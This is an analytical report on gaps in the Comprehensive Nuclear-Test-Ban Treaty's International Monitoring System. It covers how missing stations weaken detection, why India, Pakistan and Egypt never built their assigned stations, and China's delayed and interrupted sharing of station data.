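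Gaebler and Ceranna removed primary stations at random, repeating the calculation 100 times for each number of stations. With 44 of the 50 working, the average threshold was less than 0.05 units higher than with all 50. With half working it was about 0.2 units higher, and with 30% working it was about 0.4 units higher.

The table converts these losses into yield. A factor of 2 means the smallest detectable explosion is twice as large as it would be with the full network.

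| Primary stations working | Area | Source | Rise in threshold (mb) | Yield factor, slope 1.0 | Yield factor, slope 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 49, in 2001 | World average | NORSAR | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 35 of 49, in 2001 | Worst point, southwest Asia | NORSAR | 0.47 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 38 of 50, in 2007 | Asia, much of Africa, Indian Ocean | National Research Council | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
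| 44 of 50, simulated | World average | Gaebler and Ceranna | Below 0.05 | At most 1.1 | At most 1.2 |
| 25 of 50, simulated | World average | Gaebler and Ceranna | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 15 of 50, simulated | World average | Gaebler and Ceranna | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Interruptions at certified stations also reduce detection. In 2024 the certified primary stations delivered about as much data as 40 perfect stations would have. Interpolating between the simulated results for 44 and 25 stations gives a world average threshold a little under 0.1 units higher than with 50 perfect stations. This increase is the basis for the estimate that today's gaps raise the smallest detectable yield by about a quarter.

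The studies agree less about the threshold itself. Gaebler and Ceranna put it at 3.9 on average in the northern hemisphere and 4.2 in the southern. *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability* (2019), a conference abstract, gives 3.1 to 3.4 in the northern hemisphere and 3.4 to 3.7 in the southern. The estimates differ partly because Gaebler and Ceranna measured noise at 0.8 to 2.2 hertz, although many stations record faint signals more clearly at higher frequencies. They describe their estimate as conservative. The gap in the northern hemisphere is at least 0.5 magnitude units, which is more than the simulated effect of losing half the stations. The comparisons between a full and a partial network are probably more reliable than either study's absolute thresholds.

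All of these figures are also averages over time. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that estimates the detection threshold every ten seconds from the data that arrive. Signatories can use it to see how far an outage weakened coverage of a particular place. If one government accuses another of a test, the tool can show what the network could have detected at the time.

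Large earthquakes weaken detection the most. After one near the coast of Peru in July 2001, the detection threshold rose by more than one unit across South America, and by 1.9 units near the epicentre. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025 weakened detection for several hours. A host can choose when to switch off a station, so an annual average may understate how much detection is lost in a deliberate outage.

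### Why some stations matter more than others

The IMS has more than 30 seismic arrays. *Seismic noise suppression* (2026) reports that 26 of them are in Eurasia and only one is in Africa, in Niger. Losing an array in northern Europe would leave others nearby, but losing the one in Niger would leave Africa with no IMS array.

Individual stations also differ greatly in sensitivity. In NORSAR's 2009 ranking for distant events, the best primary station, in central Australia, could detect events almost two magnitude units smaller than the worst at the same distance. Fifteen of the top sixteen stations were arrays. The exception was BGCA in the Central African Republic, which ranked seventh with a single set of sensors.

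BGCA, the predecessor of primary station PS11, had sent no data since 7 January 2003 because of operating difficulties. The official list still shows PS11 as not built. NORSAR's researchers wrote that restoring BGCA would help greatly, and that turning it into an array might make it the most sensitive station in the network. One of the seismic gaps that most reduce detection is therefore in a state that has ratified the treaty.

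Even a mediocre station can be valuable where there are few others. The simulation removed stations at random, which spreads the gaps around the world, but four of the five uncertified primary stations are assigned to countries between central Africa and South Asia, so it probably understates the loss there. NORSAR found a loss of 0.47 units in southwest Asia, which shows how large a regional loss can be, though a station in Turkmenistan that started operating in late 2009 has probably reduced that loss.

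### Identification suffers first

Detecting an event means establishing that something happened. Locating it means working out where and how deep it was, and identifying it means deciding whether it was an explosion, an earthquake or something else. When a nearby station is missing, identification usually degrades first.

Analysts can tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of seismic wave. Explosions mainly produce P-waves, which push and pull the ground in their direction of travel, while earthquakes are better at producing S-waves, which move it from side to side. At high frequencies, the ratio between the two can identify even very small explosions, but analysts need recordings from within about 1,600 kilometres. One or two stations within that range may be enough. Without them, distant stations can often still detect an explosion below one kiloton, but the National Research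 Council considers them probably inadequate for identifying it.

An older method compares body waves with the waves that travel along the Earth's surface. It works at long distances, but the surface waves of a small event can disappear in the noise. In the Middle East, the rock also weakens S-waves more than P-waves, so identifying a small event there already takes a stronger signal than detecting it.

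The Council's estimates give a rough idea of how much nearby stations improve detection. Distant stations can detect events worldwide down to about magnitude 3.8, or 200 tonnes. Stations at regional distances can detect events down to about magnitude 2.8, or 20 tonnes, in countries of concern to the United States, though this figure includes stations outside the IMS. The disputed 2020 event near Lop Nor, at magnitude 2.75, was close to the regional limit.

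Losing a station also makes location estimates less accurate, especially if all the remaining stations lie on one side of the event. An on-site inspection can cover at most 1,000 square kilometres, a circle about 18 kilometres in radius, so a larger error could send inspectors to the wrong place. The Council expects IMS data to be precise enough in most cases. Depth also matters because an event more than about ten kilometres down is unlikely to be an explosion.

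### What missing auxiliary stations cost

Auxiliary stations only help to analyse events that the primary stations have already detected, so a missing one leaves the official detection threshold unchanged. Its absence mainly makes events harder to locate and identify. The threshold therefore understates the importance of the uncertified auxiliary stations in China and Iran.

Some auxiliary stations are more sensitive than most primary ones. For events within about 2,200 kilometres, NORSAR's best auxiliary station, on Spitsbergen in the Arctic, would have ranked fourth among the primary stations. The National Research Council notes that the detection threshold for the Russian test site at Novaya Zemlya is lower than the Council's map shows, because the map leaves out that station. Some auxiliary stations can also stand in temporarily for primary ones, according to *Auxiliary Seismic Network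 of the International Monitoring System Challenges and Opportunities* (2023).

In Gaebler and Ceranna's simulation, using auxiliary data continuously for detection lowers the threshold by about 0.1 units on average. The gain is larger where primary stations are sparse and auxiliary stations fill the gaps, as in the Middle East and around Kazakhstan. The lowest thresholds on their map fall from about 3.6 to 3.2. A gain of 0.25 to 0.5 units is therefore plausible for some regions, but not for the world as a whole.

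The Council considered the change technically straightforward and recommended an exercise to test its benefits. The obstacles are political, since the change would go beyond the treaty's terms for auxiliary stations and might give the CTBTO new duties to maintain them. A lower threshold would also give analysts many more small events to identify, since about 21 events a day exceed magnitude 4 and about 210 exceed magnitude 3.

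### Why the wind decides which radionuclide station matters

The detection lost when a radionuclide station is missing can't be expressed as a seismic magnitude, because it changes with the weather. Radioactive material from an explosion tends to travel in a plume for a week or two, and the plume can pass between stations. A station that would detect the plume one day may be upwind of the same test site the next.

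For this reason the National Research Council reports coverage as a probability. In a CTBTO calculation from around 2011, a network of 79 particle stations had, on average, about a 97% chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion in the atmosphere within 14 days. A network of 39 noble gas systems had about an 88% chance of detecting an underground explosion of the same size, if a tenth of the radioactive xenon escaped promptly. Installing noble gas systems at all 80 radionuclide stations would raise that to almost 97%.

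Doubling the number of noble gas systems would thus add only about nine percentage points, so losing one system usually lowers the world average only slightly. But the 88% figure applies only if every planned system works and the gas escapes. At the end of 2025, only 32 of the 40 planned systems were in place. The Council judged that xenon might be detectable beyond the test site after at least half of underground tests near or above one kiloton.

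The gaps in particle coverage matter less for detecting an atmospheric test, because infrasound stations and American satellites can detect one too. With 42 infrasound stations, the network could detect a one-kiloton explosion across 80% of the Earth's surface, and the Council expected the full 60 to cover 90 to 95%. Neither technology can replace the xenon evidence from an underground test.

Radioactive gas also decays as it travels, so if the nearest working station is far away, the gas may be too faint to measure when it arrives. The IMS station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon-133 about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test. That isotope has a half-life of about five days, so only about a seventh of it was left.

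Stations that detect nothing also provide useful evidence. Analysts use weather models to trace air backwards from a detection, and clean samples from other stations help them rule out possible sources. A station that sends no data cannot provide that evidence. After the larger North Korean test in 2009, no radionuclide detections were reported. The Council suggested that the rock around a larger explosion may seal in the gas more effectively. If so, additional stations would not have helped.

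## India, Pakistan and Egypt: stations assigned but never built

Eight of the 19 unbuilt stations, including three of the four unbuilt primary seismic stations, were assigned to India, Pakistan and Egypt. India withdrew its four stations from the draft treaty in June 1996, and they still have no host. Pakistan and Egypt are assigned two each and have built none of them. India's and Pakistan's public objections concern the treaty and who must join it, and have little to do with monitoring.

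### How India's stations left the treaty

India was due to host stations until a dispute over the treaty's entry into force, according to *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the negotiations, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). On 28 May 1996 Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, issued his first full draft. It suggested that the treaty should take effect only once 37 named states had ratified it. These states were due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory.

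Britain had argued that a state which agreed to host part of the verification system had, in a sense, already committed itself to the treaty. China and Russia wanted a rule that would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, the three nuclear-capable states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Ramaker, the chairman, feared that both would reject any draft without one. He later described the formula as a placeholder, but Russia declared itself satisfied with it, and China and Pakistan endorsed it, which left him little room to change it.

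Scientists who had worked on the network warned against the link. It gave any country offering a station a veto over the treaty and put that country under pressure to ratify. Two more countries added stations soon afterwards, which showed how awkward it was to base a legal list on a network whose design was still changing. India called the tactics of some nuclear powers "coercive" and threatened to withdraw its stations. On 26 June it wrote to the president of the Conference on Disarmament, insisting that the draft no longer mention any monitoring facility in India.

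Withdrawing its stations would have taken India off an entry-into-force list based on station hosts. But I. K. Gujral, then India's foreign minister, told parliament in his *Statement Re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) that a new entry-into-force clause appeared two days later, on 28 June. The final list of 44 states is based on participation in the Conference and possession of reactors, so India remained on it after withdrawing its stations and could still block the treaty's entry into force.

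Johnson concludes that the strategy backfired badly, because working with the network might over time have drawn India closer to the treaty. That may overstate what a softer clause could have achieved, since India would probably have stayed outside the treaty under any formula. It had already rejected the draft on other grounds before it withdrew the stations. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who was prime minister for 12 days that May, reportedly authorised nuclear tests at once but lost a confidence vote before they could take place. The link does seem to explain the lost stations, however, because India threatened to withdraw them in protest against it.

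### India's reasons in its own words

Arundhati Ghose, India's chief negotiator, explained the decision on 20 June 1996 in a speech recorded by the Conference on Disarmament. She objected mainly that the draft treaty banned explosions but left the nuclear powers free to refine their weapons in laboratories and by computer simulation, and she called it a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty". India wanted the ban to be one step in eliminating all nuclear weapons by a set date, but the draft only referred to disarmament in its preamble, in non-binding terms.

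Ghose also gave security as a reason in the speech. "Countries around us continue their weapon programmes," Ghose said, and India "cannot accept any restraints on its capability" unless other countries agreed to eliminate their own weapons. Ghose rejected any wording on entry into force that affected India's "sovereign right to decide" whether to join. The speech contained no objection to seismometers or air samplers on Indian soil.

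In September India proposed amendments to the treaty in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 9 September 1996 from the Permanent Representative of India* (1996). One would have barred parties from developing or improving nuclear weapons, and another would have committed them to negotiations on eliminating the weapons within a fixed period. A third would have brought the treaty into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, though no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The Assembly adopted the treaty the next day without these changes. By May 2008, 144 states had ratified it, according to CTBTO's *Ten years since India and Pakistan conducted nuclear tests* (2008). Under India's clause, the treaty would have bound all of them, whether or not India joined.

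RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option open. India's tests on 11 and 13 May 1998 support his claim about its motive. The charge of insincerity is harder to defend, because Ghose had said openly that India would keep its capability for as long as others kept theirs.

India declared a moratorium after its 1998 tests. That September, Prime Minister Vajpayee told parliament that India wanted to conclude its talks on the treaty so as not to delay entry into force beyond September 1999. India never signed. *India is a de facto member of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, argues that the moratorium meets the treaty's basic obligation. This is fair for the ban on explosions, but a party must also take part in verification, and India hosts no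 station through which other governments could check its promise.

Indian critics also argue that the entry-into-force clause breaks the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. This legal argument is weak, because the clause makes other countries wait for India but does not oblige India to do anything. In practice, the clause exposes India to blame and pressure while the treaty is not in force, which may be what the critics resent.

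### Could another country take the four places?

The treaty lists stations alphabetically by host, and the four entries marked "to be determined" are where India would appear. IS28 and RN35, for example, come directly before stations in Iran. The four entries would have given India a primary seismic station (PS20), an auxiliary one (AS39), an infrasound station (IS28) and a radionuclide station (RN35).

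The Commission can assign these stations to another country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Protocol*, statements at the signatories' meeting of 19 November 1996 made clear that the Commission may decide the location and type of these stations, "whether they are in India or elsewhere". It does not have to use the treaty's formal procedure for technical changes. The Commission had the same freedom over two primary stations that the treaty assigned to a country without giving coordinates, PS26 in Niger and PS38 in Saudi Arabia. Niger's station is now certified.

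Reassigning an entry would therefore take a decision by the Commission's members and a willing host. The station would then need the usual site survey, budget, installation and certification. The entries have stayed blank for thirty years even though the legal requirements for reassigning them are modest.

In the CTBTO's 2026 volume of fellowship papers, Artur Frantz, Abdul Moiz Khan and Ashika Prasad propose discussing the four entries at the Commission's next session or at one of the conferences on bringing the treaty into force. They suggest that regional bodies such as the African Union or the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) could nominate sites. The African Union seems more promising, because SAARC decides by unanimity and both India and Pakistan are members.

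One argument for waiting is that India might want its stations back when the treaty enters into force, which cannot happen until India ratifies it. Even then, India would have no duty to host them, because its name is not on the lists. The argument was stronger in 1998, when India was discussing the treaty with other governments. A seismic station in a neighbouring country would recover part of the lost coverage, since seismic waves cross borders. A replacement for the radionuclide station is harder to site, because it would detect nothing if it were upwind of a test.

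### Pakistan waits for India

Pakistan left its two stations on the list when India withdrew. PS29, a primary seismic station, is planned for Pari, and IS38, an infrasound station, is planned for Rahimyar Khan, roughly 200 kilometres from India's test site at Pokhran. Pakistan would therefore help monitor its rival's test site as well as its own territory.

During the negotiations Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said publicly that Pakistan would sign if India did. Outlook India's *India Spells Out Its Terms* found this curious, because Pakistan had criticised the treaty as discriminatory on some of the same grounds as India, and India's signature would not make the text any fairer. The position makes more sense as military policy, because Pakistan did not want to give up testing while India could still test.

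According to UNIDIR, British officials concluded from Pakistan's position that a strict entry-into-force clause would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would then follow rather than be the only one left out. George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia's nuclear politics, warned in a memo that June that requiring India's accession would be self-defeating if India was unlikely to join. Perkovich was right. Pakistan voted for the treaty in September but did not sign it, and Akram told the General Assembly that Pakistan would wait until the regional situation warranted signing.

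Pakistan has linked its signature of the treaty to India's, but a country needs only an agreement with the Commission to host stations, so the link gives Pakistan no legal reason to leave its stations unbuilt. Pakistan has become an observer at the Commission, which lets it attend meetings without taking part in decisions. In May 2018 a CTBTO team met senior foreign ministry officials in Pakistan, the first official meetings of this kind there. CTBTO reported afterwards that this engagement had created a "favourable backdrop" for building the two stations. It also noted that Pakistan had proposed a joint testing moratorium with India.

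Eight years later both stations were still only planned, and Pakistan had signed no facility agreement. According to the official table for the end of 2025, work on IS38 had not begun. PS29 may have got slightly further, because the table shows one contract under negotiation for a primary seismic station, which could be for Pakistan, Egypt or the Central African Republic. Pakistan can attend the meetings as an observer whether or not it builds anything, which may be one reason the contacts have produced so little.

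### Egypt's silence about its stations

Egypt has signed the treaty, so it presents none of the legal complications of a non-signatory host. It was assigned two seismic stations, the primary station PS16 at Luxor and the auxiliary station AS29 at Kottamya, near Cairo.

Egypt's position on the treaty is mostly about Israel. In 1996 it was among the states that most wanted entry into force to require ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan. According to UNIDIR, the Arab states generally backed a strict clause to bind Israel. The final list of states that must ratify includes all three countries and Egypt itself. Egyptian officials have since linked Egypt's ratification to Israel's joining the NPT.

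Egypt does not appear to have said publicly why it has not built its stations, or whether it is holding them back as a bargaining chip. Its reason for not ratifying the treaty does not explain this, because Israel has not ratified either and still hosts certified facilities.

CTBTO fellowship papers, relying partly on a CTBTO official, list more general reasons why states avoid facility agreements. Governments worry that sensors could reveal military movements and that others could use the data for intelligence. Some lack money or trained staff, and some doubt that the treaty has a future. Concerns about intelligence would apply to both Egyptian stations, PS16 and AS29. Running costs are a less likely explanation for PS16, because the Commission pays to operate primary stations, but they could matter for AS29.

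In May 2026, Frantz, Khan and Prasad still listed both Egyptian stations, PS16 and AS29, as planned. Work on AS29 had not begun at the end of 2025. PS16 may be the primary station with a contract under negotiation.

### Staying outside the treaty and refusing to host

The table compares Egypt, India and Pakistan with four other states that have not ratified the treaty. It counts laboratories as well as stations.

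| State | Position on the treaty | Facilities assigned | Certified in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | 38 | 38 (37 until October) |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | 3 | 3 |
| Egypt | Signed, not ratified | 2 | 0 |
| Pakistan | Not signed | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Not signed | 2 | 0 |
| India | Not signed | 0, after withdrawing its four | None to certify |
| North Korea | Not signed | 0 | None to certify |

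Israel and Egypt have the same legal position but opposite records as hosts, so a government can refuse to ratify the treaty without depriving the network of data. The United States has not ratified either, and according to Frantz, Khan and Prasad, this makes it reluctant even to sign a facility agreement before the treaty is in force. It nevertheless had 37 certified facilities by May 2026, and the last of its 38, the infrasound station IS54 in Antarctica, was certified in October.

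Signing the treaty may still matter. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia are the only designated hosts that have not signed, and none of their four stations is certified. But two countries are too few to prove that signing makes a difference.

Saudi Arabia has come closest. PS38 is near the town of Halban, on the old, hard rock of the Arabian Shield. Rodgers and Al-Amri's *Calibration Data for PS38 in the Central Arabian Peninsula* reports that the University of California had earlier run a seismic station at the site with American government funding. Rodgers and Al-Amri were collecting recordings near the site to improve the monitoring of explosions in the Middle East. An American weapons laboratory and a Saudi university were thus able to study the area around the station together, although Saudi Arabia was outside the treaty.

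Accounts conflict on whether the two Saudi stations, PS38 and AS96, had been built by 2026. One paper in the fellowship volume, by Rayan Alahdal, Faris Almaari and colleagues, describes both as planned, while Frantz, Khan and Prasad leave them off their list of planned stations. The 2019 station list shows both as built. The official table for the end of 2025 supports that list, because it counts one primary station and seven auxiliary ones as installed but uncertified, and those totals are correct only if they include PS38 and AS96. The stations are therefore most likely finished and waiting for certification. Saudi Arabia had not signed the treaty by July 2026.

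Alahdal and colleagues attribute Saudi Arabia's position to regional security and a wish to keep its strategic options open. They recommend that the country sign facility agreements for the two stations, which would show support for verification without committing it to the treaty.

### Which regions lose coverage

The published estimates combine all the missing stations in a region and give no separate figure for India, Pakistan or Egypt. The largest is NORSAR's 2001 estimate of a loss of 0.47 magnitude units in southwest Asia. It probably excludes India's share, because the one primary station missing from NORSAR's planned network had no agreed location, which matches PS20. The National Research Council's later estimate, for a much wider area, was less than half as large.

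Frantz, Khan and Prasad say that South Asia, the Middle East and Africa need stations most, but give no figures. In a 2017 essay republished by South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, Sylvia Mishra and Sarah Bidgood argue that stations in India and Pakistan would also improve the detection of small tests in China, Central Asia and the Middle East.

The network can still detect some nuclear explosions in South Asia despite these gaps. When Pakistan tested on 28 May 1998, the IDC was still installing its first software and received data from only some of the primary stations, but according to CTBTO, automatic processing produced reasonable first estimates of the location. India and Pakistan declared their tests that year and were not trying to hide them. A much smaller, secret explosion would be more likely to escape detection.

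### Proposals for hosting without signing

The Commission has tried to build closer ties with India before asking it to join the treaty. In May 2019 the Commission's head, Lassina Zerbo, offered India observer status and access to the network's data. "I'm not asking India to ratify," he told Indian journalists in Vienna, according to The Weekend Leader's *Nuclear test ban body offers India 'observer' status* (2019). He said the data was useful for studying earthquakes and tracking radioactive material.

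Cuba's case is somewhat encouraging. Much like India, it had complained that the ban allowed computer simulation and subcritical tests, which use nuclear material but set off no self-sustaining chain reaction. It attended the Commission as an observer from 2015, received several visits from Zerbo, and signed and ratified the treaty on the same day in February 2021. But Cuba had no nuclear weapons programme to protect. Pakistan, the closer comparison, has been an observer for years without signing the treaty or building its assigned stations.

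The data may also be a weak incentive. At a CTBTO conference in 2017, a team that included Indian researchers presented an analysis of 17 years of earthquake data derived from the network, so Indian scientists could already get some of what Zerbo was offering. More generous access would remove one of the few practical advantages that signatories have over non-signatories, without guaranteeing a station in return. In 2026 Frantz, Khan and Prasad were still recommending ways to win India over, including free site surveys and demonstrations of tsunami warnings.

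Mishra and Bidgood make the more ambitious proposal that India and Pakistan build stations as a confidence-building measure (a limited step to reassure a rival). India would build the four stations it withdrew and Pakistan its two, and either could go first. Each would have better evidence that the other was keeping to its moratorium. The two governments have accepted similar arrangements before. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them since 1992. The stations would also improve earthquake data and speed up tsunami warnings in a region where the 2004 tsunami killed more than 230,000 people.

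Krepon, an American analyst of South Asian security, had made a similar suggestion to India around 2011, presenting stations and data as a way for the country to show that it managed its weapons responsibly. He conceded that this was a poor substitute for bringing the treaty into force, but saw little chance of persuading the holdouts to ratify it.

Mishra and Bidgood address the main objections. India regards the treaty as discriminatory and might see a station as a first step towards accepting it. They reply that joining the network does not oblige a state to go any further, and the Saudi stations support this. Pakistan is unlikely to move before India, and the treaty gets little public debate there. They have no real answer to this, except that a Pakistani station might put India on the defensive. Neither country has built a station since they wrote.

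Frantz, Khan and Prasad also address India's complaint about loopholes. They propose that the nuclear powers voluntarily announce the date, place and purpose of major subcritical experiments and hold yearly briefings on them. This might reassure some hosts, but it falls well short of India's 1996 demand that the nuclear powers stop improving their weapons and agree to eliminate them.

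## China: stations that stayed silent for years after they were built

Unlike Egypt and Pakistan, China has built most of the stations the treaty assigns it, but for years it sent none of their data to Vienna. Data began to arrive on 1 January 2014, after talks that included the Chinese military. It stopped for more than a year in 2018 and 2019, and the United States later cited that interruption among its reasons for suspecting secret nuclear tests. A gap between contracts is a better explanation for the interruption, although China could probably have ended it sooner.

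### Built but not connected

China is due to host 11 stations and a laboratory. Ambassador Zhang Yishan told a conference on bringing the treaty into force that China had set up a national authority to build and run them (Zhang, 2005, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Zhang Yishan, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). He said the work was "progressing smoothly" but did not say when data would reach Vienna.

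At least one station was working by 2011, almost three years before any Chinese station sent data to Vienna. That year, the radionuclide station RN21 in Lanzhou detected radioactivity from the Fukushima accident in Japan. Its operator, Meng Lei, recalled in CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) that the readings had helped give local people accurate information.

In August 2013 the infrasound station IS16 at Kunming was nearly finished. It would bring the number of installed stations in China to ten, at a total cost of about US$11 million, according to CTBTO's *China's Foreign Minister Wang Yi reaffirms commitment to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013). None of the stations was connected to the International Data Centre (IDC). China and CTBTO had spent two years discussing "technical and other issues" about the data, but CTBTO did not say what those issues were.

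China does not appear to have publicly explained the delay. The best-documented reason, given by Aust and colleagues, is that China did not want uncommitted states to benefit from its data, but this is a second-hand account of Chinese policy.

Military secrecy is a plausible second reason. The General Armament Department, part of the Chinese military, oversaw technical cooperation with the CTBTO, so the foreign ministry could not settle the matter alone. But no published document shows that the military objected to releasing the data.

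Technical problems probably explain less of the silence. RN21 was already taking measurements, and data began to flow within five months of a political agreement, so there cannot have been much technical work left.

### The agreement of August 2013

Lassina Zerbo became head of the CTBTO on 1 August 2013 and made his first official visit to China within days. According to The Astana Times' *New Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Chief Visits China, Seeks Treaty Ratification*, he said there that he wanted data to reach the IDC and, through it, all the signatories. Foreign Minister Wang Yi assured him of China's support. But the agreement to start sending data came from Zerbo's meeting with Zhang Yulin, a deputy head of the General Armament Department.

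Under this limited agreement, China would provide data for testing and evaluation, the trial period in which the IDC checks a station's performance before certification. China did not have to ratify the treaty or sign a facility agreement. Physics Today's *China agrees to participate in nuclear test ban data sharing* (2013) noted that observers did not take the new openness as a sign that China would ratify.

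Chinese station managers trained in Vienna for two days in September. They learned how to keep stations running through power cuts and harsh weather, but much of the course covered how to set up contracts for testing and evaluation, according to CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers*.

CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014) announced that data from "key" stations had begun to arrive on 1 January, but did not say how many stations. By December 2016 six stations were sending data regularly. That month RN21 became the first to be certified, and four more followed between September and December 2017. At least one of the six was therefore sending data without a certificate.

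Two of the stations certified in 2017, PS12 at Hailar and PS13 at Lanzhou, are primary seismic arrays with nine sensors each. In theory, each array can detect events about half a magnitude unit smaller than a single sensor can. The two arrays filled an important gap in the region's coverage, according to *2017*, CTBTO's notice about the four certifications.

### The interruption of 2018 and 2019

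Relations still looked good in January 2018, when Zerbo visited China to celebrate the new certifications. Wang Yi committed China to certifying more stations, according to CTBTO's *Remarkable progress*. Later that year, or soon after the visit, all five certified stations stopped sending data.

The interruption became a public dispute in April 2020. The U.S. Department of State's *Executive Summary of Findings on Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control* (2020), part of a yearly report to Congress, accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from its stations, as quoted by The Dispatch (2020). It also cited extensive digging at the Lop Nor test site, the use of chambers to contain explosions, and signs that China might be preparing to operate the site all year. It argued that all of this together raised concerns about whether China was keeping to the American "zero-yield"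 standard, which rules out even very small nuclear explosions.

A CTBTO spokeswoman gave a different account in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. She said the data stopped in 2018 after the stations completed testing and certification, and resumed in August 2019 when negotiations with the station operators over contracts for the next phase ended. She said the data had been virtually uninterrupted since September 2019.

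This fits the way the CTBTO runs its network. Local institutions operate certified stations under contracts with the organisation, as CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* explains. The Chinese stations had been sending data for testing and evaluation, and that phase ended with certification. Most likely, one set of contracts ran out before the next was ready.

Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, went further and described the interruptions as part of the normal process of certifying stations. That seems too generous, because the stations were already certified and should have been delivering at least 98% of their data. Contract negotiations may be routine, but the operators could have kept transmitting during them instead of leaving stations silent for more than a year.

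The silence does not look like a technical fault either. Four institutions ran the five stations: a geophysics institute, two disease-control centres and a radiation-monitoring centre. Yet all five stations stopped in 2018 and had resumed by the end of August 2019. That suggests a central decision, or at least a shared one, not to transmit without contracts. Such a decision can defensibly be called "blocking", but "frequently" is harder to defend because the CTBTO's account describes one long interruption. That interruption fell partly within 2019, the year under review, but ended more than seven months before the summary appeared.

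Little evidence connects the interruption with secret testing. According to The Washington Times (2020), the full American report, published in June 2020, acknowledged "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data but did not rule out forbidden activity. In CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020), Rebecca Hersman pointed out that most of the items about Chinese testing were concerns rather than findings of a violation. She found the public evidence from Lop Nor inconclusive.

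The timing could still look suspicious, because the US government concluded in 2019 that China probably carried out several tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018, the year the data stopped. A later compliance report did not repeat that conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

Switching off the stations would also have done little to hide very small experiments. The National Research Council's formula gives a one-tonne explosion at Lop Nor a magnitude of about 1.5, far below the 2.8 that stations at regional distances can detect. An experiment inside a containment chamber would probably be smaller still. Losing two arrays would have mattered more for a much larger test, although stations outside China would still have been recording.

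Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied publicly that China was keeping to its moratorium and had made important contributions to the Commission's work. He criticised the United States for refusing to ratify the treaty, but he did not explain the missing data in the remarks that Kimball quotes.

Some later accounts get the date wrong. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, places the alleged blocking in 2020, the year of the disputed event near Lop Nor, but the CTBTO dates the interruption to 2018 and 2019. PISM may have taken the year from the American report.

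### The data centre in Beijing

The PS12 and PS13 arrays each collect recordings from nine sensors at a central facility and send them to China's national data centre in Beijing, where an independent subnetwork relays them to the IDC in Vienna. Such arrangements are common, and ten signatories run more than 70 links of this kind, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. But the Chinese authorities could use this one to stop the data from both arrays at a single point.

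The station digitally signs its data, so it would be hard to alter them afterwards without being caught. The signing equipment holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to compute a code from each batch of data. Recipients check the code with a matching public key. If someone changes the data after signing, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid new code without the private key. Timestamps from GPS satellites make it harder to pass off an old, quiet recording as a new one.

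*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended public-key methods for agreements with many members. These methods let a government verify a recording without being able to forge one. If everyone who needed to check the data shared a secret key instead, any of them could forge a recording, and a host accused of a test could claim that somebody else had fabricated the evidence.

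A signature does not prove that the sensor was measuring the real world, because someone with access to the equipment could feed it an artificial signal, which it would sign as usual. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* therefore called for protecting the sensors against tampering and authenticating the commands sent to stations. The CTBTO fits tamper-detection devices to equipment enclosures. *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that neighbouring stations provide a further check because their coverage often overlaps. A falsely quiet record from Lanzhou would look odd if stations in other countries had recorded an explosion nearby.

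The radionuclide stations RN20 in Beijing and RN22 in Guangzhou are manual, so staff handle the filters that trap particles from the air. Someone could swap a filter before it is measured, and the measurement would still carry a valid signature.

Authentication also can't make a host send data. Draelos recommended storing data at the station for a short time, which lets the operator send missing recordings after a broken link is repaired. A government that wanted to withhold the recordings could withhold the archive too, but staff in Vienna would notice. They can see when a station's data are missing, and they investigate every failure, including those caused by rodents chewing through cables.

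### What brought China in

Diplomacy is the most likely explanation for China's 2013 agreement to share the data. The agreement came after two years of talks and within a week of Zerbo's taking office, at a meeting with the military department that controlled the cooperation. The earlier talks may have largely settled the terms, with the visit serving as a convenient occasion to announce them. In either case, the CTBTO asked only for data from existing stations, and China could agree without changing its position on ratification.

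The training cannot have caused the decision, because it came later. It probably made the decision easier to carry out, since the operators had to learn how to arrange the contracts under which they would send data.

Status gave China an incentive to cooperate throughout. Zerbo urged other countries to follow China's leadership, and General Feng Danyu, a senior official in military procurement, said in 2016 that certification "shows to the outside world China's positive attitude toward the CTBT". China also donated two noble gas detectors of its own design for an inspection exercise in 2014, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This record was useful in 2020, when Zhao cited China's contributions in answer to the American charge. However, China could have gained the same prestige before 2013, and prestige did not prevent the interruption in data in 2018.

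The technical benefits look weaker. Randy Bell, the director of the IDC, suggested in 2014 that the data flow would help China with disaster mitigation and scientific research. But China already had the recordings from its own stations, and as a signatory it was entitled to everyone else's whether or not it sent any. It stood to gain mostly help with running the stations to a high standard.

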